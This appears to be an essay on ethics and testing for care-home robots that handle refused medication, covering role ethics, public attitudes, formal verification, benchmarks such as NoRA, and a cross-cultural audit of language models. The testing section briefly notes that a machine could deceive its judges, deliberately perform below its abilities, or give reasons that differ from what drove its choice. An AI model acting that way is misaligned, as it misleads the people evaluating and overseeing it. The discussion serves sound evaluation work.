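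The second kind of answer is based on Confucian role ethics. Kant's tests apply to any rational being, but role ethicists see people as children, parents, friends, teachers and officials, and think they become good by living these relationships well. In the Analects, Confucius answers a question about government by saying that the ruler should be a ruler, the minister a minister, the father a father and the son a son. Each has duties to the other, so a ruler who neglects his people fails in his role, and so does a minister who only flatters the ruler. Correcting someone respectfully is part of a good relationship, so a robot that went along with an improper request would be a bad helper even if no rule forbade it.

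An appeal to a role gives the resident a reason she can apply to other cases, and the robot can make one even when no rule covers a request. But the appeal works only if people agree on what the role is. If the resident thinks the robot works for her and the home thinks it works for the nurse, the phrase "as your helper" will mislead her. Miller argues that robots cannot hold institutional roles. If so, a robot that calls itself her carer also claims a standing it doesn't have. The robot could avoid this by talking about what the home's carers owe their residents.

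Role language is most dangerous when a resident refuses treatment. "A good patient takes her medicine" also appeals to a role, and it pressures someone who is entitled to say no. A Confucian could fairly reply that good carers listen, but a robot designed to get residents to take their tablets may never mention the carer's side of the relationship. The safest arrangement is probably for the robot to follow rules when deciding what to do and use roles to help explain its decisions, but never to persuade anyone to accept treatment.

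The robot's manners matter as well. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) summarises earlier findings that robots that cheat or are rude make people uncomfortable and less willing to rely on them. A correct refusal in an insulting tone could therefore make her trust the robot less the next time it brings her a tablet.

### Jobs that people would give a robot

Hale (2026) reports in *People are warming up to robots at work* that support for robots at work is growing, but that it varies with the use and with people's age and region. Trust remains low for jobs that need empathy, and most people say they would not want a robot to care for them.

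*People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported nine studies in which people disliked having machines make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines lacked a complete mind. Several years of talking to chatbots may have changed that belief. Other objections do not depend on whether robots have minds, and making robots more intelligent would not resolve them. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* (2025), 16 participants, or 19 per cent, worried about how robots would handle morality. One pointed out that the robot's morals would depend on its programmer's, and asked "who says that person is right?" Another thought that only those who can be held accountable should make moral decisions.

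These attitudes are compatible with the results from the mine story, because participants learned that a robot was already in charge of the switch before they gave their opinions. Someone may think that no robot should have that job and still say that a robot that has it should save the four miners.

A general "no" to robot care is also hard for a care home to use, because the person who gives it might happily let a robot bring her newspaper but want a person there when she refuses a pill. Advocates of narrow roles for robots recommend the same division. Homes would learn more by asking about one task at a time. They should also ask their own residents, because most adults in a national survey don't need care and are imagining what it would be like.

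### Stories, laboratories and real robots

Experiments with written stories are good at isolating causes because researchers randomly assign people to versions that differ in one detail, such as whether the nurse is a robot. But people's answers also depend on details the researchers didn't mean to test. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven such experiments. When the story described the robot as if it had a mind, people held it more responsible for bad results than for good ones. After the researchers removed these descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility, people gave more credit for good results than blame for bad ones. In the mine story, the robot "recognizes" the danger and "decides" what to do, so these verbs may account for some of the blame it receives.

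A robot's appearance also affects how people judge its decisions. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, Laakasuo (2023) showed people photorealistic pictures of the agents. Participants condemned utilitarian decisions less when a human or a pleasant-looking robot made them than when a creepy robot did, while creepy robots won more approval for keeping to deontological rules. *Robots in the moral loop* reports that the difference in blame between humans and robots shrinks as robots look more human. Judgements of a humanoid at a railway switch may therefore not carry over to a care home's robot, which may look like a cabinet on wheels.

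Laboratory studies can record how people behave with a real robot, but usually only for a single visit. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (2017), Arnold and Scheutz called for longer studies, including studies of groups, to learn whether people would keep secrets from a robot, treat it as a witness, or suspect it of serving distant authorities "behind the code". Eight years later, *Robots in the moral loop* found that most of the evidence still came from one-off laboratory encounters.

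Questionnaires are badly suited to detecting residents' secrets and suspicion, which are what a care home most needs to know about. A resident may sincerely rate a rule about telling the nurse as "acceptable", then hide a tablet in her napkin when the robot is at her bedside. A synthesis of 162 studies that compared matched encounters found that people were less helpful and less morally engaged towards artificial agents than towards humans, so someone who would feel bad about lying to a nurse may not mind lying to a machine. Most experiments also end before people have had time to tire of the robot. A resident who thought its first report to the nurse was reasonable may resent the fortieth, and may by then have stopped telling the robot the truth.

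## Testing a robot's choices before and after release

Before a care home lets a robot handle refused tablets, someone has to find out how well it will do so. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that imitating people's moral answers is a poor test. In such a test, judges might ask the robot about some refusals and see whether it answers as a good nurse would. A machine can deceive its judges with the right words, or reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Imitation can also hold a machine below its abilities. For example, a robot that can check the medication record in a second might seem more human if it forgot to, as a tired nurse might.

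The verification they prefer requires the robot to represent its norms explicitly and reason in a way people can inspect, so that before it meets a resident, its designers know how it will decide.

Language models have heightened the worry that a system may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call this the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. They want adversarial tests, which try to make a model fail, as well as tests that confirm what it can do.

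*The Moral Turing Test* (2024) defends the moral Turing test as a good sufficiency test, meaning that a machine that passes acts morally, but one that fails might do so too. Such a test may help settle whether a machine can act morally at all, but a care home needs to know what a particular robot will do at the bedside. Anderson and Anderson's "ethical Turing test", as *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes it, is closer to what the home needs. It compares the action a machine prefers with the one an ethicist would choose, so the machine gets no credit for fluent prose. But a machine that agrees with ethicists on 28 questions may still get the next one wrong.

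### The house that would not evacuate

Verification also has a weakness, because it covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) give the example of their own smart-home program, which could turn on the lights and start an evacuation. It followed the principle of double effect, which HERA used to rule out the lie to Mr Smith. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and the lights being on a value of −1, because lights use electricity.

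When a fire broke out in the dark, the program would not evacuate the house. People needed the lights to see their way out, but the model counted having the lights on as a bad effect worth −1, and the principle forbade using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The program had applied the principle correctly. Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved the model without noticing the problem, so they don't consider approval by the people affected sufficient. The designers at first disagreed about how to fix the problem. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards assigning the −1 to the electricity used, which is a side effect of having the lights on.

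Dennis and Fisher therefore check both that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, which this one did, and that it does the right thing in particular scenarios, such as always evacuating in a fire, day or night. Checking scenarios can expose a fault like this one, but only if somebody thinks to include a fire at night.

### Checking every possible run

Formal verification uses logic to prove that a program meets a stated requirement. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied one form of it, model checking, to the consequence engine of Winfield's hole robot. They rewrote the engine as a small program with a finite number of possible states and expressed a requirement in logic. A second program, the model checker, then checked every possible run of the first for violations of that requirement.

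*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the original engine added up weighted scores, whereas the rewritten one compares how severe each outcome is and who suffers it. The proofs therefore apply to the rewritten engine and not to the program that steered the real robots.

The simulated world was a grid of five squares by five, with a hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one step, and each of two people had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at each step. One property that Dennis and colleagues verified was

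□((danger ∧ path) → □¬fallen)

Here □ means "always" and → means "if … then". The three words in brackets stand for the robot's beliefs. Whenever the robot believes that the first person is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it never later believes that she has fallen in.

The researchers could not prove that nobody ever falls into the hole, because in some runs the hole lay between the robot and the person. They did prove the property above for the second person as well, but she still fell in with a probability of about 72 per cent. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, and whenever both people were in danger, the hole was between the robot and her. The robot then had no safe path to her, so the property did not require it to save her.

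Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes (the person or the robot falling in the hole, and either of them having a collision). That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 for all four, far more than the 33 runs in which the real robot had two people to save. In every case, the engine followed its designers' intended priorities, selecting an action that it predicted would put a person in the hole only if it predicted the same for all the other actions.

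None of this shows that the robot's beliefs are true. A similar proof for the care-home robot could show that it always reports a refusal it has registered, but not that it registers a whispered "no". People also don't behave like the ones on the grid, who could only stay put or walk towards danger. A resident may take a tablet to make the robot leave, then spit the tablet out. Dennis and colleagues add that their engine depends on the quality of its simulator, considers only one action ahead and gives an outcome the same severity in all circumstances. They expect this to be too simple for many robots in the home, where privacy and reporting conflict.

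*Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) notes that most formal verification in robotics concerns the robot and its internal structure. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) concludes that formal reasoning establishes what holds within a model, while experiments show how well the model fits the world. Testing a robot meant to report refusals requires both kinds of evidence.

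Designers can also have a separate program enforce the rules while the robot works. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) does this for an assistive-care robot, with a proof of concept on a real machine. Experts also reviewed the rules, which is useful because a program can perfectly enforce a rule that is too crude. Under one refined rule, if a user wants the door closed for privacy but the room is too warm, the robot asks what the user prefers before acting. The reviewers were experts in ethical reasoning systems and software, so a care home would also want nurses and residents to review the rules.

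### Proposing an action and giving reasons

Model checking works on programs whose runs a computer can go through one by one. Dennis and Fisher accept that systems which learn their ethics purely from data may currently be beyond formal verification, which leaves testing. Written moral questions are the easiest test to give. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them, and also asked the participants to tell the two apart. In *NORA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) cite this experiment in reporting that models sometimes match or exceed people on written cases, but they argue that such tests show little about whether a model can recognise what matters in a real situation and act on it. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell,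 Kilov and Lazar also object that existing tests give the verdict too much weight relative to the reasoning.

Li and colleagues' benchmark, NoRA, consists of 1,420 video clips of everyday activities, filmed from the point of view of the person doing them. It tests vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. The model sees about five seconds of video as a series of still frames and has to think of possible next actions itself, whereas NormAct's planners chose from a menu. In the most demanding version, the model must also support each action with reasons, and each reason with facts visible in the scene.

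People wrote the reference answers for 190 clips, taking 30 to 45 minutes over each and listing on average about seven facts, five reasons and three reasonable actions. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers for the other 1,230. A model's score for a clip is

R = (Q_A × Q_F × Q_S)^(1/3)

Q_A measures how well the model's actions match those in the reference answer, and Q_F does the same for the facts. Q_S measures whether the model attached the right facts and reasons to the right actions. Because the formula multiplies the three parts, one low score reduces the result more than it would in an ordinary average. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.4, compared with an ordinary average of 0.57.

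Li and colleagues tested twelve models. These results come from the version that asked for facts, reasons and actions.

| Model | Actions | Facts | Support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.368 | 0.423 | 0.379 | 0.385 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.348 | 0.435 | 0.379 | 0.381 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.327 | 0.433 | 0.342 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.283 | 0.403 | 0.368 | 0.340 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest score of the twelve models. GPT-5.4, which was given the annotators' instructions, scored 0.553. Most models did best on facts and worst on actions, so they could usually describe a scene but missed many reasonable responses to it. If someone refused a tablet, such a model might identify the tablet, the frown and the visitor but assess only whether to offer the tablet again.

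The scores measure how well an action matches the annotators' reference actions, so they are not percentages of good behaviour. Li and colleagues asked three people for one immediate action in each of 30 clips, and their answers scored an average of only 0.257. The exercise was too small and informal to show that models do better than people, but it shows that a sensible action can score badly because the annotators didn't list it or described it differently.

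Even the annotators often disagreed about what to do. When two annotators worked independently on the same 20 clips, their agreement was 0.82 on the visible facts, 0.91 on the reasons and 0.81 on the possible actions, but only 0.61 on the action to choose. People who agree on the facts and the reasons can still weigh those reasons differently. A care home would therefore do better to have several nurses mark which responses are acceptable, and to fail a robot for choosing one that they all reject. It should not fail a robot for departing from one nurse's choice.

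Asking a model for its reasons exposes some mistakes that its chosen action alone would hide. In one clip, a badminton player holds out the shuttlecock to someone nearby. Qwen3-VL 8B proposed serving it over the net, which scored well as an action, but its reasons were about rallies in general and left out the person waiting to take the shuttlecock. The overall score can still be high when the reasons are wrong. When Li and colleagues replaced only the reasons in the human answers with wrong ones, the result still scored 0.83. A model's stated reasons may also differ from whatever produced its choice, which is the facsimile problem again. The test involves no physical action and nobody who can object, so a good score is a reason to proceed to a trial but cannot replace one.

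### Whom to help first in four countries

A robot that serves several residents also has to decide whom to help first, and views on this differ somewhat between countries. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, tested whether language models reflect these differences. They wrote nine scenarios in which a robot must choose whether to first help many people or few, young or old, or those of higher or lower status. In one scenario, a therapy robot must choose whether to help three residents with dementia first or a single resident with dementia, when all four are at risk of severe distress.

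The audit tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Each model answered in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. With four prompt styles and 100 repetitions, the models made 57,600 decisions in total. None of them was among the newest when the audit appeared, so the results may not hold for the model in a robot bought today.

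For comparison, Ng and Kasneci used the Moral Machine Experiment, which collected about 40 million decisions on whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. People in all four countries preferred to spare the larger group, but much more strongly in the United States than in Japan. A model that reflected this difference would help the larger group first more often in its American answers than in its Japanese ones.

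To measure the tracking, Ng and Kasneci took every pair of countries and calculated Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) ÷ (C + D + T)

C is the number of pairs that the model put in the same order as the survey, D is the number it reversed, and T is the number of ties. The score ranges from −1, when every pair is reversed, to 1, when every pair matches the survey. The models barely tracked the documented differences. They scored 0.086 over 864 pairs, which means they matched the survey on only about 74 more pairs than they reversed.

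In the many-or-few scenarios, the models often gave the same answers for every country. Ng and Kasneci divided the results into cells, each containing one model's 100 answers to one scenario for one country and one prompt style. In 93 of the 192 many-or-few cells (48.4 per cent), the answers showed no variation by country. The share was 23 per cent for the dementia scenario and 69 per cent for a hotel evacuation.

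Naming the country in the prompt did not change tau on average, and also asking the model to reason step by step made tau slightly negative. Adding examples of the country's tendencies raised tau to 0.319, but the examples made identical answers more common in the many-or-few scenarios.

A robot can match local preferences and still act wrongly, and Ng and Kasneci present the survey as a description of preferences, not as a standard for robots. People in all four countries leaned towards sparing those of higher status. If a robot gave a chief executive a rehabilitation session before a homeless patient, to the degree local opinion favoured, it would score well on tracking preferences but treat the homeless patient unjustly. The survey was also about deaths in car crashes, and nobody has shown that the differences between countries apply to therapy sessions.

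Identical answers can be acceptable. A robot that always helps three residents before one does what most people in each country would prefer. To reflect a weaker preference, it would have to help the one resident first on some evenings but not others, in the same circumstances. A home could be fairer by using a rule that nobody waits last twice in a row.

The differences between models are harder to justify. In the American status scenarios, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person about 3 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite about 90 per cent. Two homes with the same policy could treat the same resident in opposite ways because their robots used different models.

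### A sequence of tests for the refused tablet

A care home and its supplier can start by testing the hard rules with a model checker, which goes through all the possible runs of a model of the robot's program without putting any resident at risk. They would specify that the robot never forces a tablet on anyone, and that it tells the nurse within five minutes of registering that a resident has refused a listed drug. The checker might find a run in which a fall alarm arrives in the fourth minute and the robot drops the message to the nurse. If a language model chooses the robot's actions, nobody can go through all its runs, but engineers can put a small program between the language model and the motors and verify that program instead.

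Unstated norms need a different test. The supplier can show the robot staged recordings of refusals and ask what it would do and why, without listing possible actions or hinting at what matters. One recording could include the visitor by the bed, to test whether the robot would say the drug's name in front of her. Unlike written questions such as those in ASIMOV, the recordings also test whether the robot can tell a refusal from a yawn.

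The testers should then vary the context, changing one fact at a time while the refusal stays the same.

| Change | Should the robot respond differently? |
|---|---|
| The vitamin is now insulin | Yes, it should call the nurse at once |
| The resident has become confused since yesterday | Yes, it should tell the nurse about the change |
| The resident used to be a judge instead of a cleaner | No |
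| She refuses in Spanish instead of English | No |

A robot that treats vitamins and insulin alike is ignoring the difference in risk. If it asks a cleaner three times and a judge once, it has a bias that can be seen only by comparing recordings.

Next comes a trial with residents who have agreed to it, within the robot's operating limits, which are the places, tasks and conditions for which its makers designed and tested it. For the tablet robot, these might be one corridor, the day shift and drugs that a resident can safely take late, with a nurse close by. The trial would reveal how often the robot mishears people, and whether residents give in just to be rid of it. It cannot reveal much about rare failures. If the robot handles n refusals without a serious mistake, the highest failure rate p still reasonably compatible with that record is given by

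(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For 100 refusals, p is about 3 per cent. A home with two refusals a day would need 50 days to establish even that. A 3 per cent chance of mishandling refused insulin would be far too high, so the nurse should keep handling those cases.

Once the trial begins, the home should log every time a nurse overrides the robot and every complaint from a resident or relative. Ten overrides involving the same painkiller probably mean the rule about it is wrong. Some mistakes will never appear in the log, because a nurse can't override a decision she doesn't hear about, and a resident who hides her tablets is unlikely to complain. Staff should also review a random sample of the refusals the robot accepted, and record any tablets they find in napkins or under pillows.

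The home has to retest the robot when the supplier changes the model or when the setting changes, for instance because the home starts taking residents with dementia. It also has to test repairs, because a fix can fail, as when Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after a recall. Staff can take 200 refusals from the log, remove the names, run the new software on them and compare its decisions with the old ones. If six decisions have changed, a nurse can review those six before the robot goes back to the bedside. New kinds of resident need new recordings, because refusals by people who understood what they were refusing are a poor test of how the robot will respond to someone who mistakes it for her son.
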